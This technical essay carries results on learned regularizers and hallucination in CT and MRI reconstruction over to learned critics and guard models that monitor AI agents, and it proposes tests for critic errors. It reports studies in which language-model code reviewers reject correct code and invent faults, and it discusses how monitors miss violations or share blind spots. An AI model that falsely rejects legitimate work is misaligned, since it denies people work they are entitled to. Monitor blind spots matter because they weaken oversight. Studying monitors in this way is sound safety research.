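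A *weakly convex* critic may curve downwards, but only up to a fixed limit. For a filter response of size t, one convex curve from the study gives a penalty of 5t² up to t = 0.1 and t − 0.05 beyond that, so the penalty is 0.95 at a response of 1 and 4.95 at 5. Minimising this penalty therefore tends to shrink even genuine edges. The weakly convex version subtracts a second curve, which is t²/2 up to t = 1 and t − 0.5 beyond. The resulting penalty is 0.45 at both 1 and 5, so it no longer grows as an edge gets sharper over that range. In noise removal, the data term curves upwards enough to compensate for the critic's downward curve, so the whole objective can remain convex.

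Subtracting one convex network from another gives a critic that can express more than a single convex network can. *Why the noise model matters* (Banert, Brauer and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a compromise, because reconstruction then needs specialised solvers.

At the top of the ladder are deep networks with no such restriction. One of them, the *least-squares residual* regularizer, contains a network U that cleans up images and charges

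R(x) = ½‖x − U(x)‖²,

which is half the squared change that U would make. An image that U leaves alone costs nothing. This critic has about 4 million parameters and can express "either pixel will do", but its objective may have many valleys, and the solver may stop in a poor one.

### Larger critics need more expensive training

Hertrich and colleagues implemented critics at each of these levels of expressiveness in one code base. They trained the critics on greyscale photographs and tested them by removing noise from 68 others. They also varied the training method, which mattered as much as the network.

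*Bilevel training* reconstructs training images with the current critic, measures the error against the true images, and adjusts the critic to reduce it. *Adversarial training* is the method of Lunz and colleagues, applied here to small patches. *Score matching* adds noise to clean images and trains the critic so that its slope predicts the noise. Neither adversarial training nor score matching measures the quality of the final reconstructions.

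| Critic | Parameters | Bilevel training (dB) | Adversarial training (dB) | Score matching (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex ridge | 15,000 | 28.0 | 28.0 | 27.9 |
| Weakly convex ridge | 15,000 | 28.6 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| Plain convolutional network | 200,000 | 28.9 | 28.3 | 27.6 |
| Total deep variation | 400,000 | 29.2 | 28.6 | 28.0 |
| Least-squares residual | 4 million | 29.3 | not reported | 27.6 |

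TV scored 27.3 dB. With bilevel training, replacing TV with the convex critic cut the squared error by about 15%. Allowing the critic to be weakly convex cut it by another 13% without adding parameters, and moving to the largest networks cut it by another 14%.

The last gain depended on the training method. With adversarial training, the deep variation network scored only 0.1 dB higher than the weakly convex critic. With score matching, it scored 0.5 dB lower, and the 4-million-parameter network fell below the convex critic. Training that network to pick out artefacts, which also takes little compute, left it at 27.1 dB, slightly worse than TV. The small critics scored nearly the same with every training method. They also trained faster. Bilevel training took an hour or less for the weakly convex critic and between 13 and 41 hours for the largest network.

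Most critics of AI behaviour learn to separate good examples from bad ones, which resembles adversarial training. The equivalent of bilevel training would be to run an agent with the critic in place, examine what the agent did, and use that to correct the critic. If that is too expensive, these results favour a smaller critic, but only if a large behavioural critic wastes its extra capacity in the same way when nobody checks the agent's resulting behaviour.

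The largest networks also produced the most convincing mistakes. In a test photograph of a castle with a large window, all the nonconvex critics got the window's geometry wrong, and the two largest produced attractive windows that differed markedly from the real one. Noise removal has no null space, so strong noise alone was enough for a critic's biases to affect the fine detail. Such an error would barely change the average PSNR, because the window fills only a small part of one picture.

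### From photographs to chest scans

In a second experiment, Hertrich and colleagues used the critics they had trained on photographs to reconstruct chest CT scans. Using five scans, they adjusted only two numbers for each critic, its weight and the image scale. In a third experiment, they trained the critics on chest scans, with the scanner's forward operator included. TV scored 31.0 dB.

| Critic (bilevel training) | Trained on photographs (dB) | Trained on chest scans (dB) | Difference |
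|---|---|---|---|
| Convex ridge | 32.2 | 32.3 | 0.1 |
| Weakly convex ridge | 32.7 | 32.9 | 0.2 |
| Total deep variation | 33.2 | 33.7 | 0.4 |
| Least-squares residual | 33.1 | 33.7 | 0.6 |

The larger networks lost more by training on the wrong images, but they still did better than the smaller ones. This is evidence against the simple rule that small critics are better on unfamiliar data, but only for well-trained networks and varied photographs. After score matching, the least-squares residual network scored 30.3 dB on the chest scans and the plain convolutional network 30.0, both below TV.

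### Walnuts and diffusion priors

The benchmark by Denker and colleagues also tests *diffusion priors*, which are more expressive still. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic images by gradually removing the noise. To reconstruct an image, a solver runs this process while steering it towards the measurements. The benchmark covers several such methods, with networks of about 80 million parameters, and PnP-Flow, which uses a closely related kind of model. It compares them with a weakly convex critic of about 10,000 parameters, the least-squares residual critic of about 4 million, and TV. The test images are CT slices of walnuts, chosen because the researchers could control exactly how much information the simulated scanner recorded.

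When training and test images both came from walnuts, the middle-sized critic did best on scans from few angles. With 16 angles it scored 29.6 dB, compared with 27.7 for DiffPIR (the best diffusion method), 25.0 for the weakly convex critic, 23.2 for TV and 22.8 for DPS, another diffusion method. A further diffusion method, DMPlug, did so badly that the researchers dropped it from later tests. With 128 angles, PnP-Flow reached 33.1 dB and TV 28.5. The diffusion methods' images usually looked more realistic, according to a measure that compares images by the features a neural network extracts from them.

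The next test reduced the noise to zero while keeping all 128 angles. The scanner then records nearly everything, so a sound method should approach the true image. This is a numerical check for convergent regularization, which has also been proved for some methods.

| Method | Noise 0.005 (dB) | Noise 0.001 (dB) | No noise (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 31.3 | 38.3 | 42.6 |
| Weakly convex critic | 33.8 | 40.6 | 45.5 |
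| Least-squares residual critic | 36.0 | 41.9 | 45.8 |
| PnP-Flow | 36.2 | 42.3 | 45.4 |
| DiffPIR | 34.1 | 39.9 | 41.1 |
| RED-diff | 34.2 | 37.9 | 38.1 |
| DPS | 27.2 | 27.3 | 27.1 |

DPS gained nothing from the better measurements. At a noise level of 0.001, the squared error between its reconstructions and the data was about 130 times what the noise could explain. Size was not the cause, since PnP-Flow passed the test. Denker and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method enforces the measurements. DPS and RED-diff nudge the image towards the data, while DiffPIR and the benchmark's version of PnP-Flow solve a small fitting problem at every step. A behavioural critic can fail in the same way if decisive evidence hardly changes its verdict, and making the critic smaller would not necessarily fix this.

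### Training on the wrong images

For the test most relevant to AI behaviour, Denker and colleagues retrained every model on images other than walnuts. The three training sets were CT images of human organs, synthetic pictures made of ellipses, and photographs of celebrities' faces. The task was still to reconstruct walnuts from scans with 128 angles. TV needs no training images, so its score stayed at 28.5 dB.

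| Method | Trained on organs (dB) | Trained on ellipses (dB) | Trained on faces (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly convex critic | 29.7 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| Least-squares residual critic | 29.5 | 26.5 | 30.2 |
| DiffPIR | 24.9 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| RED-diff | 25.1 | 26.1 | 27.9 |
| PnP-Flow | 25.5 | 26.3 | 26.7 |
| DPS | 21.6 | 25.5 | 24.6 |

Only the weakly convex critic beat TV every time, by a modest 0.5 to 1.2 dB, or 11% to 23% less squared error. The diffusion priors scored below TV in eight of their nine results, and PnP-Flow scored below it in all three. PnP-Flow scored 33.1 dB when trained on walnuts, and training it on organs instead multiplied its squared error by nearly six.

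Training images that superficially resembled the test images did not reliably give better results. The organ images came from CT, like the walnuts, yet DiffPIR did far better when trained on faces. The least-squares residual critic also did better with faces than with organs, and better still with a varied collection of landscapes and other photographs. When trained on ellipses, it tended to reconstruct walnuts as flat patches. Denker and colleagues conclude that a critic of this size can generalise if its training images are rich enough. This suggests that a developer with a fixed budget should collect varied sessions before collecting many similar ones.

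The large models did better in further tests on ordinary photographs, where the researchers trained on faces and tested on animals. For sharpening blurred images, PnP-Flow's lead over the weakly convex critic shrank from 1.4 dB on faces to 0.3 dB on animals. DiffPIR, which had matched the weakly convex critic on faces, fell 1.4 dB behind on animals. How much a shift reduces performance therefore depends on the kind of image, and the walnut figures may be near the severe end of the range.

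### Blur and invented detail

The methods also fail in different ways. When Denker and colleagues limited the scan to 8 or 16 angles, the learned regularizers blurred the parts of the walnut that the data did not determine. The diffusion priors drew sharp internal structures unrelated to the real ones, even where the result fitted the measurements. In another test, the researchers covered part of a photograph of a cat. DiffPIR, which had learned from human faces, filled the gap with a human face, while the smaller critics filled it with a smooth patch.

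For a scan, blur is the safer failure because a doctor can see that something is missing. Similarly, a behavioural critic would give a middling score when the evidence is thin, and a developer could send that case to a person for review. A small critic does not guarantee such scores, since even a linear classifier can be extremely confident about an input far from its training data. The imaging result carries over only if the critic is simple in the sense that it has weak preferences where evidence is missing, as regularizers that mainly favour smoothness do.

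Blur is also useless when the task needs realistic content. Denker and colleagues say that filling a large gap in a photograph requires a generative prior. A critic that only decides whether an action may proceed rarely needs to generate realistic content.

Expressive models had a clearer advantage when the training images were right but the description of the measurement was wrong. Denker and colleagues shifted the scanner's true angles by up to 0.7 degrees but left the solver's angles unchanged, and in a separate test they gave the solver the wrong noise model. Every method lost accuracy, typically 1 to 2 dB. PnP-Flow had the highest PSNR in both tests, at 32 and at 128 angles, and the researchers judge the better generative methods more stable here than the learned regularizers. They suggest this is likely because detailed knowledge of walnuts helps to correct a faulty measurement. AI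 developers face a similar problem, because nobody knows exactly how people's intentions produce their instructions and ratings. A developer whose sessions closely match real use but whose logs are unreliable may be better off with the larger critic.

### Choosing the size

A reasonable default is the least expressive critic that beats the written rule on shifted data. A developer can then switch to a larger critic if its extra gain holds under the same shifts.

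The choice of critic depends on which shifts the developer tests. In the walnut results, the smaller, weakly convex critic's worst score after training on the wrong images was 29.0 dB. The larger, least-squares residual critic's worst was 26.5 dB, below TV, so the smaller critic is safer. But if the developer could be sure that the training data would never be as artificial as the ellipses, the larger critic's worst score would be 29.5 dB, and it would be the better choice. The larger critic also did better on Hertrich and colleagues' chest scans, after good training on varied photographs. Defaulting to the smaller critic is therefore a precaution for a developer who cannot list the likely shifts, and it sometimes reduces accuracy.

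For an agent's critic, shifted data should come from sources that the developer left out of training, such as a customer, a language, a software tool or a newer version of the agent. Randomly setting aside 10% of the sessions is not enough, because those sessions resemble the training sessions. On each omitted source, the developer should compare every candidate critic's recall and false alarm rate with those of the written rule, using the threshold chosen beforehand. An average over the sources can hide a critic that fails badly on one of them, as the least-squares residual critic failed on ellipses.

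### Whether pretrained language models are different

The walnut models learned only from walnuts, organs, ellipses or faces. A *guard model*, a language model that classifies requests or actions as safe or unsafe, has usually been pretrained on a very wide range of text. A request in Portuguese may be unlike any of its labelled examples but similar to text from its pretraining. Large guard models might therefore generalise better than small ones, the opposite of the imaging result. Denker and colleagues accept that much larger models and datasets could change their results.

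Their nearest test used Stable Diffusion 3.0, a large text-to-image model, with the prompt "a computed tomography image of a walnut". It scored 27.8 dB with 128 angles, below TV and below DiffPIR trained on faces. But Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, which makes it much harder to match the measurements, and its reconstructions differed from the data by more than noise could explain. The low score may reflect that difficulty more than any failure to generalise.

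Results from language models are mixed. The answer checker general-verifier beat a rule in three comparisons, but training with it made a model worse when the answers were matrices and sets, so a learned checker can still fail on a new kind of case. RSafe's seven-billion-parameter guard model, however, improved on an unfamiliar test when researchers gave it that test's categories in words. Of the image models, only Stable Diffusion could take a text description, and it still scored below TV.

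When a critic builds on a pretrained model, its parameter count also depends on whether that model is included. The linear probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* learns only a weighted sum, but it stopped nearly as many attacks as a separate classifier because it draws on a large language model's activations. It may therefore be enough to keep the part that learns from the labels small and let the underlying model be as large as the budget allows.

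A direct test would be to train guard models of several sizes from one family on the same labels, then compare them on languages, tools and categories of harm left out of the training data. Each size should be trained in two ways, with a probe on the frozen model and with full fine-tuning. If the larger models do better with a probe but not with fine-tuning, the benefit comes from pretraining, and giving the critic more freedom to fit the labels hurts it on unfamiliar cases.

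## Testing whether the critic invents structure

A critic that does well on average can still add details that are not in the evidence, as the diffusion models did with the insides of walnuts. This hallucinated structure is hard to spot because it looks plausible and, outside a test, people usually don't have the correct answer to compare it with. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, work out when it must occur and how large it can be. Part of their argument also applies to critics of AI behaviour and suggests how to test them.

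### The answers that fit a measurement

Given a forward operator f and noise that is always smaller than some limit ε, the *feasible set* for a measurement y contains every realistic image x for which f(x) is within ε of y. An image is realistic if it belongs to a chosen set of images, which in practice is often a dataset. The *diameter* of the feasible set is the greatest distance between any two of its members. Denker and colleagues also measure difficulty this way.

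The diameter limits every reconstruction method, hand-made or learned. Suppose a and b are the two feasible images furthest apart, and a method returns z. The distance from a to b cannot exceed the distance from a to z plus the distance from z to b, so z must be at least half the diameter away from a or b. Since both fit the measurement, either could be the true image. In the two-pixel example with one dark pixel, the diameter is about 14, so any answer is at least 7 units from one of the feasible images. Only a better measurement or a narrower set of realistic images can lower this limit.

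### When a method adds a false detail

Iagaru and colleagues define hallucination as *detail transfer*, in which a method adds a false but realistic detail to an image. Let x be the true image and d a detail that x lacks, such as a bright spot. The method transfers d if x + d is realistic and, over some range of noise, the method's output from measurements of x is close to x + d and further from x. The detail can also be an absence, as when a method removes a real lesion.

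The theory mostly concerns *consistent* methods, whose outputs match the measurement to within the noise. A consistent method can transfer a detail d only if the instrument can barely detect it. The noise-free measurements of the output and the true image each lie within ε of the actual measurement, so adding d can change the noise-free measurement by at most 2ε.

The other condition is more surprising, because it requires the method to be accurate. Since d is almost invisible, a measurement of x can be identical to a measurement of x + d with different noise, and the method then returns the same output for both. If that output is close to x + d, it is accurate when the spot is real, but it also shows the spot when there isn't one. Iagaru and colleagues consider consistent methods with realistic outputs that reproduce x + d exactly for at least one value of the noise. They prove that such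 a method transfers d to x if and only if its error on x + d is sufficiently small.

A tester therefore only needs to find an image that the method reconstructs accurately and a second realistic image that lacks some detail of the first but gives nearly the same measurement. The tester does not need to know the true image behind a measurement.

The diameter also limits the size of the detail. Both x and x + d belong to the feasible set, so d cannot be larger than the diameter. If the diameter is small for every measurement, a consistent method with realistic outputs cannot invent anything large. In practice, people estimate the diameter from a finite dataset, and such an estimate can be too low but not too high. A small estimate therefore does not rule out large invented details, though a large one is a reason to suspect them.

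Stable and confident methods can also transfer details. Suppose a method returns realistic images, and noise moves its output by less than half the diameter. Or suppose it is consistent and gives several answers to one measurement, but they differ by less than half the diameter. In both cases, its answers cluster around one image while another feasible image lies at least half the diameter away. If that other image is the true one, the method has transferred a detail. Iagaru and colleagues call these details small, but only relative to the diameter, which may itself be large. They add that training a network on noisier examples, a common way to make it more stable, does not prevent such transfers.

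This theorem shows that the method fails on at least one true image, but that image might almost never occur. A method can also avoid the theorem's conditions by returning both candidates, or a blur that nobody would mistake for a real image. A critic of behaviour could similarly answer "cannot tell".

### An anomaly missing from a brain scan

Iagaru and colleagues tested the theory on brain MRI scans with eightfold acceleration, meaning the scanner records about an eighth of the usual data. A U-Net, a standard image-processing network, filled in the rest. To construct two scans with nearly the same measurements, they copied a detail from one scan, kept only the part of it in the null space, and blended that part into another scan.

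A pineal cyst still looked realistic after this treatment, but the network's reconstruction omitted it. A mass from another scan looked very different after the treatment because much of it showed in the measurements, so no consistent method could have invented or hidden that mass in its original form.

In one example, the researchers treated a scan with a pasted anomaly as the true image and reconstructed it 11 times with slightly different noise. In the affected region, all the reconstructions were within 0.0000133 per pixel of the first one, which lacked the anomaly. They were at least 0.00125 per pixel from the true image, about 94 times as far. All were consistent with the measurements, so a radiologist would not have found the error by checking consistency or by repeating the reconstruction with fresh noise.

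A larger experiment used 2,000 pairs of scans that differed only in the ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the middle of the brain. The researchers discarded unsuitable pairs, leaving 1,686. In theory, the larger of the network's two errors on each pair must be at least half the diameter. It was seldom that small, but it was of the same order of magnitude, so the diameter is a useful rough guide to how large an invented detail might be. Because the pairs were artificial, they show which errors the network can make, but not how often it makes them on patients.

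### Good image quality and new artefacts

Iagaru and colleagues cite a patient study by Hakim and colleagues in the *American Journal of Neuroradiology*. It compared standard MRI with accelerated scans from Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial deep-learning reconstruction system. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, and 95.7% of sequences (the separate series of images in an examination) were at least as good as the standard ones. But 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts, and artefacts were more pronounced in 27.3%.

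Two patients' accelerated scans had new marks in the temporal lobes that could have been mistaken for disease. Other images from the same examinations confirmed that there was no lesion. The 84.8% figure includes every kind of new artefact, so the rate of false lesions was presumably much lower.

In *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, four neuroradiologists rated 113 pairs of sequences, comparing conventional MRI with a product from the same Deep Resolve family. The paper's finding that quality was preserved does not contradict Hakim and colleagues, because an image can deserve a high overall rating and still contain a mark that should not be there.

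In *Deep-learning reconstruction for noncontrast head computed tomography*, readers scored the same CT scans for overall quality and for artefacts. They rated the learned reconstruction higher than the older method for overall quality (4.02 versus 3.23) but slightly lower for artefacts (2.59 versus 2.71), where a lower score is worse.

Numerical averages hide small errors even more thoroughly. Take an image of 320 by 320 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1 and a mean squared error of 0.001, which is a PSNR of 30 dB. Suppose a new method reduces that error by 10% but adds a false lesion 6 pixels wide and 6 high, with an error of 0.3 at each pixel. The lesion adds only 36 × 0.09 / 102,400 ≈ 0.00003 to the mean squared error. The PSNR still rises to 30.3 dB, so the new method scores better despite the false lesion.

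Iagaru and colleagues deal with this by measuring error only within a chosen region. In the example, the typical error inside the spot rises about tenfold, from 0.03 to 0.3. But someone has to know which region to examine.

The same problem affects a behavioural critic's overall accuracy. If 10 of 1,000 test sessions involve moving a database and the critic gets all 10 wrong, it can still be 99% accurate. A developer should therefore count errors separately for each type of action.

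### Two causes of unsupported verdicts

A critic of AI behaviour makes an error comparable to a false lesion when it confidently gives a verdict that the case does not support. It may report a violation that did not occur or pass behaviour without good grounds.

One cause is missing information, such as the tool output that Claude Code's classifier does not receive. If two sessions give a critic the same input but deserve different verdicts, a critic that always gives the same verdict for the same input must be wrong about one of them. This part of the theory requires only identical inputs, so it applies without a known forward operator. The theory's bounds on size apply only if someone defines a distance between behaviours.

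The other cause is the critic's judgement, which can be wrong even when the record contains everything the critic needs. Code review is well suited to measuring these errors because researchers can test whether a reported fault is real.

### Invented faults in code reviews

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a language model called CriticGPT to critique code from ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. Contractors then compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them, and rated whether each one caught the bug and whether it included invented bugs or trivial complaints.

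CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. But longer critiques, which tended to catch more bugs, were also more likely to contain invented ones. The researchers controlled this trade-off by generating 28 samples for each piece of code and choosing the critique with the highest value of

quality score + weight × number of passages criticised.

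Suppose one critique has a quality score of 2.0 and criticises two passages, while another scores 1.4 and criticises five. If each criticised passage adds 0.1 to the score, the totals are 2.2 and 1.9, so the shorter critique ranks higher. Raising that weight to 0.3 changes the totals to 2.6 and 2.9, which puts the longer one first. Contractors who edited the model's critique caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones. They often deleted comments but seldom added any.

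A more recent study, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), measures how often models reject correct code. It uses over 700 programming tasks from three benchmarks, each with one correct and one faulty solution. Five models had to decide, without running anything, whether each program met its written description. Jin and Chen asked for the verdict in three ways: yes or no only, with an explanation, or with an explanation and a repair for any program the model rejected. The table gives the results on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions.

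| Model | Correct code rejected: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and repair | Faulty code accepted: verdict only | With explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
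| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

Asking GPT-4o to explain and repair helped it catch the 4 faulty programs it had previously accepted. But the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 43 to 120, so each additional fault it caught came with about 19 additional false alarms.

Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons given for 4,190 wrong rejections. In 48.2% of them, the reason was a supposed error in the program's logic, and in 14.1% it was a requirement that the description did not contain. Another 13.2% were for a supposed boundary mistake, such as using "less than" instead of "less than or equal to", and 11.7% came from misreading the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Most of the invented faults would therefore have been serious if real, and a busy developer might believe them.

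All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably reject fewer correct programs. Some benchmark descriptions are only a sentence long, so a few of the "wrong" rejections may reflect real ambiguity. But neither point explains why GPT-4o's rejections nearly tripled when only the requested form of the answer changed.

### Comparing critics that fit the labels equally well

The first test looks for verdicts that the labels do not determine. A developer trains several critics, for example five, varying the random starting point, the sample of labelled cases and, if possible, the underlying pretrained model. The developer keeps only the critics with about the same recall and false alarm rate on held-out cases, runs them on unlabelled logs from the agent, and records where they disagree.

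Suppose two of the critics disagree on 600 of 10,000 actions. If each action has one correct verdict, at least one of the two is wrong each time they disagree. Together they make at least 600 errors, so at least one of them has an error rate of 3% or more. This is the half-diameter argument applied to critics instead of images. Adding more critics can raise this lower limit but never reduce it.

The developer should then sort the disagreements by type of action. If the critics agree about file edits but disagree about database commands, the labels probably contain too few database commands, and people should label more of them.

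This test misses errors that all the critics share. If they all wrongly flag the same action, they do not disagree and the lower limit stays at zero. Critics share errors when they learn from the same mistaken labels, when the same information is missing from their input, or when their underlying models have similar tendencies. In Jin and Chen's study, the same four kinds of invented fault were the most common in all five models, each from a different developer. The published totals don't show whether the models rejected the same programs, but they are reason enough not to treat agreement between different companies' models as proof that they are right.

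Running one critic repeatedly is an even weaker check, as the 11 nearly identical brain scans demonstrate.

To find errors that the critics share, people have to review cases where all the critics agree. If they check 300 randomly chosen unanimous passes and find no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below about 1% (the 95% confidence limit). Among 100,000 such passes, there could still be up to about 1,000 missed violations. The reviewers should also see the full session, including whatever the critics could not read, or they will have the same blind spots.

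### Changing only what should not matter

The next test alters features that should not affect the verdict. For an agent's session, these might include variable and file names, the date, the user's writing style or the language of the request. The developer makes several versions of each session and counts how many verdicts change. If a verdict changes, the critic has misjudged at least one version, and the feature that caused the change is one it has wrongly learned to use.

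The list of irrelevant features should include the requested form of the answer. When Jin and Chen changed that form, GPT-4o's verdict must have changed on at least 77 of the 164 correct HumanEval programs (47%). A developer should therefore test a critic with the exact instructions it will be given in use.

A critic can pass this test and still invent violations. A critic that flags every session containing the word "delete" gives the same verdict when the developer changes the date or the file names, and one that flags everything never changes its verdict. This is what the theorem about stable methods means in practice.

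The test also depends on someone's judgement of which details are irrelevant. Renaming a file from "test_data" to "customer_data" could rightly change the verdict on deleting it, even though a file's name may seem unimportant.

### Removing the decisive evidence

Sampson and Melchior (2023), in *Spotting Hallucinations in Inverse Problems with Data-Driven Priors*, removed evidence from images of galaxies. They trained a diffusion model on about 600,000 galaxy images, deleted the right half of a new image and reconstructed it. The model filled in a plausible right half. For each pixel, they then calculated

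score = information from the model − information from the data.

Information here means how precisely each source determines the pixel's brightness, and it equals one divided by the squared standard deviation. Suppose the data give a brightness of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the model predicts 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The data then supply 0.25 and the model 1, so the score is 0.75. The best estimate is (0.25 × 10 + 1 × 0) / 1.25 = 2, much closer to the model's prediction than to the measurement.

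In the deleted half, the score was mostly positive, as it should be. But it was close to zero near the galaxy's centre, because the model only weakly constrained the image there. On the intact image, the score also became positive towards the outskirts, where the signal is faint. A positive score therefore indicates that a detail comes mainly from the model, but it may still be correct.

Critics of behaviour seldom keep the two sources of information separate, so a developer has to remove the evidence by hand. People mark the lines that justify each verdict. These might be the lines where the agent sends a password to an outside address, in a flagged session, or where the user explicitly permits it to delete a branch, in a session that passed. The developer replaces those lines with neutral text of similar length and runs the critic again. As a control, the developer also runs the critic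 on a copy of the session with the same number of irrelevant lines replaced instead.

If a critic still flags 120 of 200 sessions after the lines marked as violations are deleted, those 120 verdicts did not depend on those lines. Some may still be correct, because a session can contain a second violation, so people need to judge the shortened sessions afresh. Any flag on a session where they find no violation is invented. A pass is equally suspect if the critic still gives it after the user's permission is deleted from the session.

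The developer should also try the reverse and insert decisive evidence into a harmless session, as Iagaru and colleagues did with the cyst. If the verdict does not change, the developer should then check whether the inserted text reached the critic, because retraining the critic will not help if a filter removed the text.

This test doesn't detect when the critic uses the right lines but misinterprets them. A critic that treats "do not delete the backup" as permission to delete it will change its verdict when that line is removed, so it will appear to work. Edits can also make a session look unnatural, and the critic may react to that. The control edits reveal this problem only if they look equally unnatural.

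### Checking the evidence the critic cites

The last test requires the critic to quote the part of the record that supports its verdict. CriticGPT, for example, attaches each comment to a quoted passage of code. A program can check that the quotation appears in the record, but a person or another model has to judge whether it supports the verdict. Critics also invent requirements, so the person or model must also check whether the written policy contains the rule that the agent supposedly broke.

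If the claim is about code, running the code gives stronger evidence. Jin and Chen propose a filter that runs both the original program and the model's own repair against the benchmark's tests and additional tests that follow the description. If the original passes every test, the results do not support the reported fault. The tests may still have missed a real fault, since software tests often accept incorrect code.

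Asking for evidence can make a critic invent more faults, as it did with GPT-4o. A developer can avoid this by first asking only for a verdict, recording it, and then requesting the evidence in a separate call.

A quotation doesn't prove that the critic relied on the quoted line, because it may have reached its verdict for another reason and found the line afterwards. The test is also little help in checking passes, because no single line shows that a session contains no violation.

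Planted violations can help test whether the critic passes sessions it should flag. A person takes a session that reviewers have cleared, adds one violation and keeps both versions. The critic should flag the altered version and pass the original. Because the correct verdicts do not come from any critic, these pairs can expose errors that every critic shares. McAleese and colleagues made their inserted bugs harder to detect by asking contractors to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. However, people can plant only the violations they think of.

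## What can be guaranteed about a critic

A mathematical guarantee covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody thought to test. Four guarantees are relevant to critics: that a best answer exists, that this answer changes little when the input changes little, that it converges to the correct answer as measurement noise vanishes, and that a system stays inside a set of safe states. Researchers have proved versions of the first three for some learned regularizers. The fourth comes from control engineering.

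### When a best answer exists

With some critics, the solver's objective has no minimum. In the two-pixel example, adding (t, −t) to an image leaves the measurement unchanged, so if the critic's score keeps falling as t grows, the solver can lower the objective indefinitely. A Lipschitz bound does not prevent this, because it limits only how fast the score falls.

Lunz and colleagues prove that a best answer exists if the critic has a Lipschitz bound of 1 and satisfies a technical continuity condition, and one of two further conditions holds. Either every change to the image produces a proportionate change in the measurement, or the critic's score grows without limit as the image moves away from zero, a property called *coercivity*. *Unsupervised approaches based on optimal transport and convex analysis for inverse problems* (2023) obtains coercivity by adding a small multiple of ‖x‖² to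 the score. According to the same paper, the gradient penalty used in training does not guarantee a Lipschitz bound of 1. An ordinary network always has some Lipschitz bound, but it can be very large.

These conditions also give a weak form of stability. If a series of measurements approaches y, some of the corresponding answers approach a best answer for y, but the rest need not approach the same one. *Learned reconstruction methods with convergence guarantees* (Mukherjee, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the unknown is a single number, either −1 or 1, and the crude reconstructions lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The best critic with a Lipschitz bound of 1 is −|x|. The solver minimises ½(x − y)² − λ|x|, so its answer is y + λ when y is positive and y − λ when y is negative. With λ = 0.5, changing the measurement from −0.01 to 0.01 moves the answer from −0.51 to 0.51, even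 though the critic's score changes continuously.

### What convexity adds

A convex critic lets the solver find a global minimum, but several points may tie for it. The penalty |x₁| + |x₂| is convex, but it gives (5, 5), (7, 3) and (10, 0) the same value. Adding ρ‖x‖², with ρ positive, makes the penalty *strongly convex* and breaks the tie in favour of (5, 5).

Mukherjee, Dittmer and colleagues (2020), in *Learned convex regularizers for inverse problems*, built a critic of this kind. Each layer of their network may use only non-negative weights on the previous layer's output, and training resets any negative ones to zero after every update. This makes the network convex by construction. They then add ρ‖x‖² and prove that every measurement has exactly one best answer. If the measurement changes by δ, the answer moves by at most

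βδ/(λρ),

where β is the most that the forward operator A can stretch any image.

The proof is short. Write Ψ for the network and

J(x; y) = ‖Ax − y‖² + λ(Ψ(x) + ρ‖x‖²)

for the objective. Strong convexity means that moving a distance d from the best answer raises J by at least λρd². Let two measurements, y and y′, differ by δ, and let their best answers, u and v, lie a distance d apart. Then v is a worse answer for y, and u is a worse answer for y′:

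J(v; y) − J(u; y) ≥ λρd²

J(u; y′) − J(v; y′) ≥ λρd².

When we add the two lines, the critic's scores for u and v cancel, because each appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The left side becomes 2⟨A(v − u), y′ − y⟩, where the angle brackets denote the inner product. This is at most 2βdδ, so 2λρd² ≤ 2βdδ, and dividing by 2λρd gives the bound.

In the two-pixel example, β is √2, about 1.41. With λ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, a change of 0.01 in the measurement moves the answer by at most 0.14. With λ = 0.001, the limit is about 14, the distance between (10, 0) and (0, 10), so the bound still holds but is too loose to be useful.

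Mukherjee, Dittmer and colleagues also prove that a simple step-by-step solver reaches the best answer if it uses the right step sizes. The ideal step size depends on the distance to the answer, which is unknown, but they found that a well-chosen fixed step size works reasonably well in practice.

A convex critic is less expressive than an unrestricted one. *Unsupervised approaches based on optimal transport and convex analysis for inverse problems* reports that this weakness shows in experiments, especially on CT scans from few angles. But Mukherjee, Dittmer and colleagues found that the convex critic sometimes beat the unrestricted one, particularly with few training images and a severely ill-conditioned measurement. Other methods relax the convexity requirement. *Provably Convergent Data-Driven Convex-Nonconvex Regularization* (2023) proves convergence for a framework that uses weakly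 convex networks, and *Learning Difference-of-Convex Regularizers for Inverse Problems* (2025) trains the difference of two convex networks by the adversarial method.

### Convergence to the critic's favourite

Convergence requires the weight λ to shrink to zero as the noise does, but more slowly. Suppose λ is the square root of the noise level and ρ is 1. When the noise falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, λ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the bound on the error caused by noise falls from 0.14 to 0.014. If λ instead equalled the noise level, the bound would stay at 1.41 however small the noise became.

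Mukherjee, Dittmer and colleagues prove that the answer converges to the image with the lowest penalty among all those that fit the noise-free measurement. Their abstract describes this limit as the ground truth, but the two can differ. With the strongly convex penalty above, the limit is (5, 5) even if the true image is (10, 0). The difference hardly mattered in Denker and colleagues' noise-free walnut tests, because the scanner recorded nearly everything.

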